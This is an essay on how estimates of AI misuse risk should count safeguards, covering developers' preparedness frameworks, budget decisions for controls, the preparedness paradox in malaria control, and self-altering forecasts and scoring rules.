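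Giving untested controls no credit is a forecast, like assuming that today's controls will never change, and it is usually wrong. Suppose governments and companies have promised ten controls, and each independently has a 50% chance of working. Giving them all zero credit means predicting that all ten will fail, which has a chance of one in 1,024. That chance is higher if the controls share weaknesses, but hardly anyone would put it at 100%. Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering requires people to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess. A guess about an untested control will rarely be zero, so their argument doesn't support giving no credit either.

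Giving untested safeguards zero credit makes more sense as a rule about the burden of proof. Courts presume that defendants are innocent without believing that all of them are. Similarly, a regulator can treat an untested safeguard as worthless because the company knows most about it, profits from releasing the model and can afford to run the tests. The resulting figure is the risk that remains after counting only the safeguards the company has shown to work, and the regulator shouldn't present it as a prediction.

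A rule that counts only tested safeguards leaves out some that can't be tested. A company can test its own filter, but nobody can run a trial of whether the prospect of prison deters bioterrorists. A regulator who applied the rule to everything would have to assume that the police don't reduce the risk at all, and a company would have a reason to spend money on the safeguards that test well instead of those that help most. The rule therefore suits a decision about one company's model better than an estimate for society as a whole.

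Testing can also become a formality. Safety engineers call documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety", and Feakins and colleagues worry that AI companies could produce such documents. They want safety evidence from the whole life of a system, including the choices developers make before training, and not only from tests just before release.

### How developers and regulators use both figures

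AI companies mostly avoid choosing between a figure with safeguards and one without by using each at a different stage. They first use what a model can do without safeguards to determine its risk category, and so what protection it needs. They then decide whether to release it by judging the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

OpenAI's 2023 policy called for scoring each model with and without its mitigations. Testers would run the same evaluations on both versions and rate each one low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The score before mitigation determined how well the company had to protect the model from theft, since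 a thief can bypass the safeguards.

The 2025 policy replaced the scores with two capability thresholds. A model reaches the "high" threshold for biology if it gives novices real help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from rising as novices get more help from other AI systems. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "critical" model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development of such models until it had specified those safeguards.

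Under this policy, OpenAI no longer scores the risk that remains after mitigation. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new requirements for minimising risk as stronger. In the online forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic wrote that the policy "isn't much of a commitment". The critic has a point, because outsiders could at least have checked a model's score against the old limit, whereas the leadership now decides what counts as sufficient.

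Press coverage of the change shows how easily people confuse risk before mitigation with risk after it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". But the old limit of medium applied after mitigation, while the new label of high describes what a model can do without safeguards. The old policy also allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored high before mitigation if safeguards brought it down to medium. The new policy may still be looser, but we can't tell that from the two labels alone.

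According to the same article, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI would then be reasoning like a bystander, taking the rival's conduct as given and considering only how much risk one more model would add. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result if every company waits for another to go first. Anterola and colleagues fear this kind of race to the bottom, in which one company's weaker rules pressure the others to match them.

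Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the policy again in August 2026. The company had found early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this evidence and the Hugging Face incident had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The two-stage procedure works best when the danger begins at release. If a model can attack other companies' computers during a test, or a thief could copy it before launch, developers need to assess much earlier how much risk remains with safeguards in place.

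Other developers also assess what a model can do separately from whether it is safe to release. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, defines its critical levels as capabilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". For general release, a committee must then accept the argument that the model is safe enough. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both findings concern what the model can do, so neither is an estimate of the risk with safeguards on. Together they show that a model below a threshold can still be dangerous enough for safeguards to matter.

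Companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while DeepMind's describes the extra harm to expect from it. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's high threshold without crossing DeepMind's. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose making the thresholds comparable by converting them into expected annual harm under each way of releasing a model, with the same minimum for every company to meet. Their calculation counts only one kind of control, restrictions on access, and they state that it doesn't determine whether a model should be released.

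A company gets no credit under any of these procedures for a law that might pass next year or a safeguard it hopes to build. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for instance, requires the safeguards to exist before release. This fits both the choice argument, since the company decides on its own safeguards, and the evidence argument, although a safeguard can exist without having passed a demanding test.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lets companies count safeguards in their favour but not assume that they will work perfectly. Signatories define levels of risk mainly by what a model can do, and then decide whether each risk is acceptable. In making that decision, they must leave a safety margin, partly to allow for safeguards that someone might get around or switch off. The code doesn't fix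 the size of the margin, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions about release.

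## Using the estimate to decide how much effort controls deserve

Governments and charities also use risk estimates to decide how much to spend on controls. They may spend too little if a forecast is low, or too much if an estimate of the risk without controls is high.

### From a low forecast to a smaller budget

The finance minister who took the 0.72% forecast as a reason to cut the budget for controls might set out the argument as follows:

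1. The forecast risk of catastrophic misuse is low.
2. Effort should match risk.
3. So the government can cut its effort.

The second premise is standard in risk management. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then allocate effort "in proportion to expected harm".

The first premise is flawed because the 0.72% forecast was calculated with a 70% chance of stronger controls. If that chance falls to 20% without the budget, and the chance of having no AI-specific controls rises from 10% to 60%, the forecast becomes 1.52%. That is more than double the figure that persuaded the minister and well above the regulator's 1% limit.

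This argument undermines itself, because the 0.72% estimate depends on the effort mostly continuing, and acting on the conclusion would make the first premise false. Someone who closed their umbrella in the rain because they were dry would be making the same mistake. The argument looks circular but strictly speaking isn't, since none of its premises assumes the conclusion.

The minister's argument works only if the risk would stay low after the cut, and the forecast gives no evidence for that. If the minister had asked a forecaster directly, the forecaster would have said 1.52%.

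A closely related argument really is circular. Suppose an agency defends its safeguards as adequate because an independent forecaster puts the risk at only 0.72%, but the forecaster chose a low figure because the agency had said its safeguards were adequate. They are relying on each other's judgment, and neither has tested the safeguards.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced the minister's problem in the 1980s, when about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), Morgenstern, who directed the agency's Office of Policy Analysis, warned that some problems, such as water pollution from industry and cities, ranked low because the agency had worked so hard on them. That work might have to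 continue just to keep the risk from rising. Morgenstern added that the study hadn't examined "what would be lost" if the agency did less, so the ranking could help the agency decide where to invest but not where to cut.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later described a "disparity between risk and priorities" at the agency. Hazardous waste sites, which the experts had ranked as a fairly low risk, were getting far more money and attention than indoor air pollution, which they had ranked higher. A successful programme would also have a large budget and a low remaining risk, so that combination doesn't show a mistake. But GAO may have been right about waste sites, because Morgenstern thought their risks looked low even without much past effort.

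### Quoting the unmitigated risk to justify new effort

Campaigners can make the opposite mistake. A charity that wants money for AI safeguards might tell donors that the annual risk without AI-specific controls is 2.0%, five times the 0.4% risk with stronger controls. Both figures may be correct, but they don't show that the charity can bring about any of that reduction.

Suppose governments have nearly finished putting the stronger controls in place, with a 95% chance that these controls will be in force and a 5% chance that all AI-specific controls will collapse. The forecast is then 0.48%. Even if the charity could eliminate the chance of collapse, it would lower the risk by only 0.08 percentage points. A donor who credited it with the whole gap between 2.0% and 0.4% would overestimate its effect twentyfold.

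80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective but less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. The number of children who would die without vaccines shows the value of having vaccination programmes, but it is little help in estimating what the next million dollars would achieve.

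When the harm is severe and irreversible, the minister's error is usually worse than the donor's. The minister may lose a control that was preventing a catastrophe, while the donor wastes money that could have reduced some other danger. This difference doesn't justify exaggerating what a new project can do.

The unmitigated figure is useful for showing what a country would lose if all its AI-specific controls disappeared. A figure that leaves out only new controls, such as the Delphi study's business-as-usual estimate, can help judge whether people are paying enough attention to a danger. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks that large companies acknowledge with the severity the Delphi experts assigned to each. Its main comparison used the business-as-usual figures because many companies weren't acknowledging the risks, let alone adding mitigations.

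The comparison showed no clear relationship between severity and acknowledgement, and neither did a repeat using the experts' figures for a world with pragmatic mitigations. The correlation in the repeat was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.20, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong tendency for companies to acknowledge the worst risks least. Running the comparison both ways took little extra work and tested whether the result depended on the choice of figure.

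### The difference a control makes

Neither the risk with a control nor the risk without it determines how much the control is worth. Its value is the difference between the two:

value of a control = risk without it − risk with it

A risk of 0.1% a year may justify a lot of spending on controls if it would rise to 2% when the spending stopped. Controls may deserve hardly any money when the risk is 5% but nothing anyone can buy would reduce it.

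Most funders can only make a good outcome more likely, because they can't directly switch a set of controls on or off. Suppose a grant pays for staff who keep AI-specific controls from lapsing and prepare stronger ones, and that it moves 10 percentage points of probability from the world without controls to the world with stronger controls.

| World (invented figures) | Annual risk | Probability without the grant | Probability with the grant |
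|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific controls | 2.0% | 20% | 10% |
| Today's controls | 1.2% | 20% | 20% |
| Stronger controls | 0.4% | 60% | 70% |
| Unconditional forecast | | 0.88% | 0.72% |

The grant lowers the forecast by 0.16 percentage points. Multiplying the 10% shift in probability by the 1.6-point gap between the worst and best worlds gives the same answer.

Either of the more obvious figures would lead the funder to overpay. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.16 points is worth $160 million a year in avoided losses. Someone who valued the grant using the whole 0.72% would pay up to $720 million a year, and someone who used the 1.6-point gap would pay up to $1.6 billion. Both would approve a grant of $300 million a year, although it would cost nearly twice the losses it prevents.

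The grant's value also depends on which outcome it makes less likely. If it moved the same 10 points of probability from today's controls to stronger ones, the forecast would fall by only 0.08 points. Preventing existing controls from lapsing can therefore be worth as much as improving them, even though it produces nothing new.

Official advice has sometimes blurred the distinction between the size of a risk and how much a programme can reduce it. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), by the agency's scientific advisers, recommends both targeting "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction" and focusing budgets on the problems that pose the most serious risks. These recommendations agree only when the largest risks are also the ones that money can reduce most. The advisers partly reconcile them by referring to the best opportunities for reducing the most serious remaining risks, but an official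 still has to choose between them when a smaller risk is much cheaper to reduce.

Morgenstern had already admitted that the agency's ranking left out how controllable each risk was. Allocating money properly would require knowing how far each programme could reduce its risk and at what cost. He still suspected that the agency should move resources to large risks it had mostly ignored, because the first steps on a problem are usually the most cost-effective. That is a sensible guess when nobody has done the full analysis, although it might be wrong for a danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

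Falling returns also mean that a modest cut can be reasonable even when abolishing the programme would be disastrous. Suppose a $100 million screening programme lowers the annual risk by 1.0 percentage point, but the last $20 million contributes only 0.02 points, a tenth of the average for each $20 million. A minister considering a $20 million cut should weigh the saving against the 0.02 points it would add to the annual risk, rather than the full point that closing the programme would add. Neither figure can be worked out from the forecast of the remaining risk alone.

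Someone still has to estimate the risk without controls, which nobody will observe. *Reducing Risk* uses the severe pollution in eastern Europe to suggest what the United States would have suffered without investing in pollution controls. The comparison is rough, because those countries differed from the United States in many other ways. AI misuse offers few comparisons even that good, because a virus or a computer attack can reach a country with excellent controls from one with none.

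### When one actor can safely do less

A low forecast can still be a good reason for a particular person or organisation to do less. Suppose a small foundation is deciding whether to fund the screening of DNA orders. Governments have already passed screening laws, funded inspectors and prosecuted companies that broke the rules. If the foundation's money would not change any of this, the risk will stay low whether or not it contributes, and it can reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

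The foundation is assuming that other people's controls are secure and don't depend on what it does. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how likely it is that someone else will step in if you don't work on a problem. For a foundation already working on screening, the better question is whether the others would carry on if it left.

Both conditions can fail in ways that are easy to miss. A law may look secure only because the foundation pays for the lawyers who defend it in court. A government may have promised to match the foundation's spending, so a $10 million cut would remove $20 million. Other funders may also be reading the same forecast. If two agencies each run a programme that would be enough alone, either can safely close its programme while the other continues, but if both close theirs because the other seems reliable, neither programme remains.

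An actor can also put less effort into controls when the risk would be low without anyone's controls. Evidence of that low risk has to come from tests without the controls, such as the laboratory trial with novices. A low forecast that assumes every model has good filters doesn't show that a company could safely relax its own.

### Counting the same controls twice

Many people who want to do good with limited money rank problems by how large they are (importance), how easy it is to make progress on them (tractability) and how few resources they receive (neglectedness). Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site on such methods, reports Robert Wiblin's criticism that the boundaries between these criteria are vague, which leads people to count the same fact more than once. Expected mitigation makes this especially likely because controls affect all three.

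80,000 Hours tries to avoid the problem by giving each factor a unit, so that multiplying them produces the good done per extra dollar:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

It calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability is the share of the *remaining* problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort on it.

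Suppose misuse would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without controls. Existing work costs $100 million a year and reduces that to 200, and doubling the spending would save another 50 lives. The scale is the 200 remaining deaths, the solvability is 25% (50 of those 200), and an extra $1 million is a 1% increase in resources. Multiplying these gives about 0.5 lives saved per extra $1 million.

A scorer who starts from the 200 deaths can easily count the controls again. The scorer might think that other people have already done the easy work and lower the solvability from 25% to 5%, which is 50 lives as a share of the original 1,000. The estimate then falls to 0.1 lives per $1 million, a fifth of the correct figure. Existing controls had already reduced both the scale and the neglectedness, so lowering the solvability counts them a third time.

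The opposite mistake overstates the value of working on the problem. Existing controls removed 80% of the deaths, so a scorer might call misuse easy to control and put its solvability at 80%. That gives 1.6 lives per $1 million, more than three times the correct figure. The 80% describes work that people have already done, and the remaining risk may be much harder to reduce. This mistake is easier to make with expected controls, because a screening law that hasn't passed yet can lower the forecast and still look like a chance to reduce the risk further.

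Counting expected controls can also lead a scorer to combine the lower risk expected after spending grows with today's smaller budget. Suppose people spend only $20 million today, but the figure of 200 deaths is based on spending growing to $100 million. If the scorer uses today's spending to measure neglectedness, an extra $1 million counts as a 5% increase, and the estimate rises to 2.5 lives saved.

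80,000 Hours advises people to assess scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both. It admits having no general way to handle problems that will receive much more effort in future, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. A scorer can avoid much of the difficulty by estimating the number of deaths with and without the grant. If even a rough estimate is available, the three separate scores add little.

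### Rankings that count mitigation unevenly

A ranking can also go wrong when its author counts expected mitigation for one risk but not for another. In the Delphi study, mitigation lowered the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment. Weapons and cyberattacks rank above misalignment on either assumption, but comparing the mitigated 12% with the unmitigated 17% reverses the order. The mitigated 12% would also fall below the 12.8% that the experts gave for catastrophe from false information under business as usual.

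This could happen without dishonesty. An official might take the misuse figure from a report that assumed governments would require DNA screening, and the misalignment figure from one that assumed no new safeguards. People who think of misuse as a familiar problem for the police may also assume a response to it without noticing, while treating misalignment as something nobody knows how to handle.

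It can be legitimate to subtract different amounts for different risks. Suppose the pragmatic mitigations have an 80% chance of arriving for misuse but only a 20% chance for misalignment, with business as usual as the alternative in both cases. The unconditional forecasts are then 13.8% for misuse and 15.4% for misalignment, so misalignment ranks first. The author has applied the same rule to both risks, and the order has changed because of a stated belief about what people will do. Readers can challenge that belief, which they couldn't do if the author had simply mixed the two columns.

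A funder couldn't decide where to spend from a ranking of forecasts alone, even a consistent one. On the Delphi figures, raising the chance of mitigation by 10 percentage points would lower the risk by about 0.9 points for misuse and 0.8 for misalignment. The experts' uncertainty is much larger than the difference between these two figures. The better investment would probably be whichever 10-point increase cost less, and the Delphi study didn't measure those costs.

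Counting expected mitigation can also change how risks rank. Competitive dynamics was among the five most severe risks under business as usual. With mitigation, its chance of catastrophe fell to 7%, below the 12% for environmental harm, which hadn't been among those five. A funder who ranks risks only after mitigation might therefore ignore competition between developers, even though the 7% estimate assumes that someone acts to reduce that risk.

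### The preparedness paradox

People can make the minister's mistake without a forecast, by looking at past harm. When prevention succeeds, little harm occurs, and the danger then seems to have been exaggerated. This is known as the preparedness paradox. People take the low level of past harm as evidence that the controls weren't needed, just as the minister did with the predicted level.

By the 1950s, the malaria control programme in Swaziland (now Eswatini) had reduced the disease so far that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. The programme's funding fell, and its staff shrank from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, *Malaria resurgence*, 2012).

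Swaziland was one of many cases. Cohen and colleagues searched the literature and found 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Earlier reports had attributed 68 of them at least partly to weaker control programmes. Many programmes weakened for reasons unrelated to their success, such as war or the end of a foreign grant, but in several cases donors seem to have moved their money because malaria had declined. In Thailand, the share of blood slides testing positive had fallen to 1.7% in 1969. Foreign donors phased out their assistance the next year, and within six years the share had risen to 8.0%.

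Only 45 of the 273 causes that Cohen and colleagues collected came with in-depth analysis, and the rest were assertions. More than half of the resurgences also had other suggested causes that helped malaria spread, such as population movement or changes in the weather. Because the review looked for resurgences, it can't show how often countries cut their programmes without one. *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* found few published studies of what happens when countries stop controlling mosquitoes, and no completed randomised trials.

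Critics of a control programme may seem right for years after its funding is cut. *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination* describes the Huai River Basin in China, which had almost eliminated malaria by 1987. In the city of Yongcheng, the local disease control centre spent nothing on malaria from 1992 to 2002. Malaria began to resurge in the basin in 2003, and spending cuts were one of several causes. An official reviewing Yongcheng's decision in 2000 would have found little sign that it was a mistake.

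The paradox can also protect useless programmes, since an official whose work achieved nothing can claim credit for the same years of low harm. Telling useful programmes from useless ones requires finding out why the harm is low. Cohen and colleagues distinguish suppressing malaria from lowering an area's underlying potential for it. Spraying houses suppresses the disease, which returns when the spraying stops. Economic development can lower the potential so far that a country no longer needs active measures.

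Controls on AI misuse divide in a similar way. Monitoring a model's users works only while somebody keeps doing it, so a year with little harm is no reason to stop. Repairing a flaw in widely used software removes it permanently, and the team that found it can move on once people have installed the repair. But new AI models may find flaws that older ones missed, so the potential for misuse can rise even while harm stays low.

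Malaria programmes also had a chance to recover, because cases usually rose over several seasons, which gave officials time to start spraying again. A government that cut its biological defences might not have time to restore them.

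## When the forecast changes the response it predicts

The minister who cut the budget after reading a 0.72% forecast reasoned badly, but a forecast can cause problems even when everyone reasons well. Suppose ministers know less about AI misuse than the forecaster does, so they sensibly spend more on controls when the forecast is high and less when it is low. Their spending changes the risk, so the forecast affects the risk it is trying to predict.

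A self-altering forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of the event it predicts. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls such predictions "weakly reflexive". In one of Kopec's examples, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters plan to toss coins. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and the announcement brings out 18 more voters for Jones. Smith's chance of winning falls from more than 99.9% to less than 0.1%, because Smith now needs all ten coin tosses. An older definition covered only predictions whose publication was enough to make them come true or false. Kopec objects that this definition excludes any prediction that depends even slightly on chance. It would therefore exclude every estimate of AI risk.

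### Finding a self-consistent figure

The published figure affects how much effort people put into controls, and that effort affects the true risk, meaning the risk once people have reacted. A forecast is self-consistent if the true risk equals the published figure. Suppose the two steps together work as follows, with both figures in per cent a year:

true risk = 2.0 − 0.8 × published figure

A forecaster who ignores the reaction would publish 2.0%, the risk if nobody tries to reduce it. People would then cut the risk to 0.4%. If the forecaster published 0.4% instead, people would relax and the risk would be 1.68%. The only self-consistent forecast is 2.0 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.11%, because publishing it would prompt just enough effort to bring the risk to that level.

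A forecaster who didn't know the formula could try to reach that figure by publishing every year and correcting for the previous year's reaction. If the first forecast were 2.0%, the next four would be 0.4%, 1.68%, 0.66% and 1.48%, with each error a fifth smaller than the one before. After ten years of corrections, the forecast would be close, at 1.21%.

If people reacted more strongly, correcting the forecast would make it worse. With 1.2 in the formula instead of 0.8, the self-consistent figure is 0.91%. A forecaster who started at 1.0% would move to 0.8%, then 1.04%, 0.75% and 1.10%, getting further from 0.91% each time. Machine-learning researchers have the same difficulty when they retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that repeated retraining may never settle, or may settle on a poor result.

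### When a correct public forecast exists

A public forecast can sometimes be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome, as two papers showed in 1954. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts generally couldn't exist, because publishing them could make them false. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered a market where a published price forecast changes what suppliers expect, and so changes the price. Herbert Simon's paper considered election polls, which can lead voters to switch to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind.

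Both papers used a theorem from topology to prove that a correct public forecast exists under certain conditions. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that it is enough for the quantities to be bounded and for the outcome to change continuously with the forecast, without jumps.

For a single probability, a graph shows why a self-consistent forecast exists if the true risk changes without jumps as the published figure changes. The published figure is on the horizontal axis, the true risk is on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The curve of true risk starts on or above the diagonal at a published figure of 0%, because no risk is less than zero, and ends on or below it at 100%, because no risk is greater than 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the published figure at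 that point is a self-consistent forecast.

The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists, but a forecaster won't necessarily reach it by repeated correction. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem implied that repeated correction would work, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake. In the example with the stronger reaction, 0.91% is self-consistent even though the corrections move the forecast away from it.

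To publish the right figure straight away, the forecaster must know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If people in the first example only half believed the forecast and so reacted half as strongly, the self-consistent figure would be 1.43% instead of 1.11%. Palacio-Vera considers these requirements so demanding that forecasters may never find the correct figure, even when one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

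The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that some forecasts of disaster can't be accurate because making the forecast changes the outcome. It suggests that this is why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. Many of them fear that a forecast that counted society's response would ease the worry that motivates the response. The essay recommends publishing conditional predictions instead, including for AI.

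A reader agreed with the recommendation but disputed the claim of a paradox. Suppose someone predicts how much money a start-up will raise, and the prediction itself influences investors. The reader pointed out that if the amount raised changes continuously with the prediction, at least one prediction will be correct, which is essentially the 1954 result. The reader accepted that this could fail if the outcome jumped, for example if a runner set out to beat whatever time a friend predicted, but considered such cases pathological.

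Jumps are more plausible than that in AI policy, because laws either pass or fail and a regulator may have a fixed threshold. Suppose governments act fully if the published risk is 1% or more and do nothing if it is lower. The true risk is then 0.4% after any forecast of 1% or more, and 2.0% after any lower forecast. No forecast is self-consistent, because those that trigger action are too high and the rest are too low.

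Uncertainty about the limit can restore a self-consistent forecast. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance that governments will act rises steadily from zero at a published figure of 0.8% to certainty at 1.2%. The self-consistent forecast is then 1.04%, at which governments have a 60% chance of acting. The reader's confidence is therefore mostly justified, since forecasters rarely know precisely what will make a legislature act. But a small change in the published figure can cause a larger change in the risk. Publishing 1.0% instead of 1.04% would raise the true risk to 1.2%. Once governments have decided, the risk will be either 0.4% or 2.0%, so the forecast will look wrong whatever they do.

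Forecasters can also get around a known limit by choosing their figure at random. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomised predictions can match outcomes on average even when the response changes abruptly. In the example with the 1% limit, a forecaster could publish 1.0% about 63% of the time and 0.99% otherwise. Over many such forecasts, the published figures and the true risks would both average just under 1%. Each forecast would still be wrong, and whether a country protected itself would depend on chance.

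### Why a self-consistent forecast can be a bad one

In the first example, publishing 1.11% is accurate, but publishing 2.0% would reduce the annual risk to 0.40%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, that difference of 0.71 percentage points lowers the expected loss by about $710 million a year. Unless the extra effort costs more than that, the country would be better off with the exaggerated forecast, at least in the first year. People who found out about the exaggeration would probably believe the next forecast less, which would weaken the reaction that made exaggerating useful.

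There may also be several self-consistent forecasts with very different consequences. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that uses AI to predict whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers are more likely to withdraw their money if the newspaper says others will. Under the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The newspaper could honestly publish either 10% or 90%, but the bank would be far safer if it published 10%.

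AI misuse could have the same feature if companies copy one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. A company that adds safeguards because it expects its rivals to neglect them is a hermit, and one that drops its safeguards because it expects its rivals to do so is a tracker. If most companies are trackers, a forecast that safeguards will collapse might help cause the collapse, but a more hopeful forecast might also come true, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

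Even if only accuracy matters, the self-consistent forecast may not be the best. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) separates two properties of a predictive model whose use changes the outcomes it predicts. A model is *stable* if it predicts the outcomes that its use produces at least as well as any other model would, so there is no reason to retrain it. It is *optimal* if its average error is the lowest that any model could achieve when each is judged on the outcomes that its own use produces. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to social benefit.

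Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, since it makes the true chance 75%. But a forecast of about 83% minimizes the average squared error, lowering it from 0.1875 to 0.1833, even though the true chance is then only about 77%. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the average error by more than the overstatement adds.

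That difference is tiny, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the outcomes and the measure of error meet certain mathematical conditions. Without such conditions they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. Perdomo shows that forecasts can be correct on average without helping to tell which cases will have which outcome.

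### What rewards for accuracy encourage

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules to reward accuracy. A rule is "proper" if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance minimises the expected penalty by saying 30%.

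This guarantee holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly, and notes that most later work also makes it. The first example shows what can happen when the forecast does affect the event. Suppose also that effort can't reduce the risk below 0.4%, however alarming the forecast.

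| Published forecast (invented figures) | True risk | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.68% | 0.0167 |
| 1.11% | 1.11% | 0.0110 |
| 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0042 |

The forecaster expects the smallest penalty from publishing 2.0%, five times the true risk. The expected penalty for the honest forecast of 1.11% is more than twice as large, because the catastrophe is then more likely and the penalty for having given it a low probability is heavy. Forecasters of rare disasters generally have this incentive to exaggerate, since frightening people into preventing a disaster makes the outcome easier to predict. The public benefits from the lower risk but can't rely on the published number.

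Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast where the forecaster expects a better score from publishing a different one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10%, although the setting was simple and invented. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that doesn't.

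Oesterheld and colleagues' remedy works only for questions with two possible answers. If there is a limit to how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome, they can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Such a rule could therefore be used for a question about whether a catastrophe will happen, but not for the Delphi study's questions, which have five levels of harm.

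A forecaster also needs influence to gain from exaggerating, and one of 272 experts answering a survey anonymously has very little. Prediction markets may also reduce the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues find that these markets lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so.

Self-altering forecasts also make it harder to learn from what happens. In another of Kopec's examples, an analyst uses a theory about one voter to predict that a candidate will win. When the analyst keeps the prediction private, a win is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, so a win supports the theory. If the analyst announces the prediction, that ratio can fall to two, rise to four or drop below one, depending on how the voters react.

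### How strongly AI forecasts move policy

The US Federal Reserve uses forecasts to set policy much more directly than anyone uses forecasts of AI misuse. Its staff forecast inflation in a document long known as the Green Book, and the committee that sets monetary policy uses these forecasts in decisions that later affect inflation. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) compared the forecasts with actual inflation from the 1970s to 2016. For several years from the mid-1980s, when the forecast was one percentage point higher, inflation tended to be about one point higher too. By the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative, and after that it more or less disappeared.

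Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that forecasters who care only about accuracy could produce the pattern in the Green Book's record if they don't know exactly how policymakers will react. A more extreme forecast provokes a larger reaction, and its size is harder to predict. Forecasters can therefore reduce their average error by publishing a milder figure than they would if they only wanted to avoid bias. In the example of the rare catastrophe, the incentive was to exaggerate, so knowing that a forecast influences policy isn't enough to tell whether it is exaggerated or understated. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that feedback is the only explanation for the Green Book's record, which other economists have attributed to forecasters who are irrational or who mind errors in one direction more than in the other.

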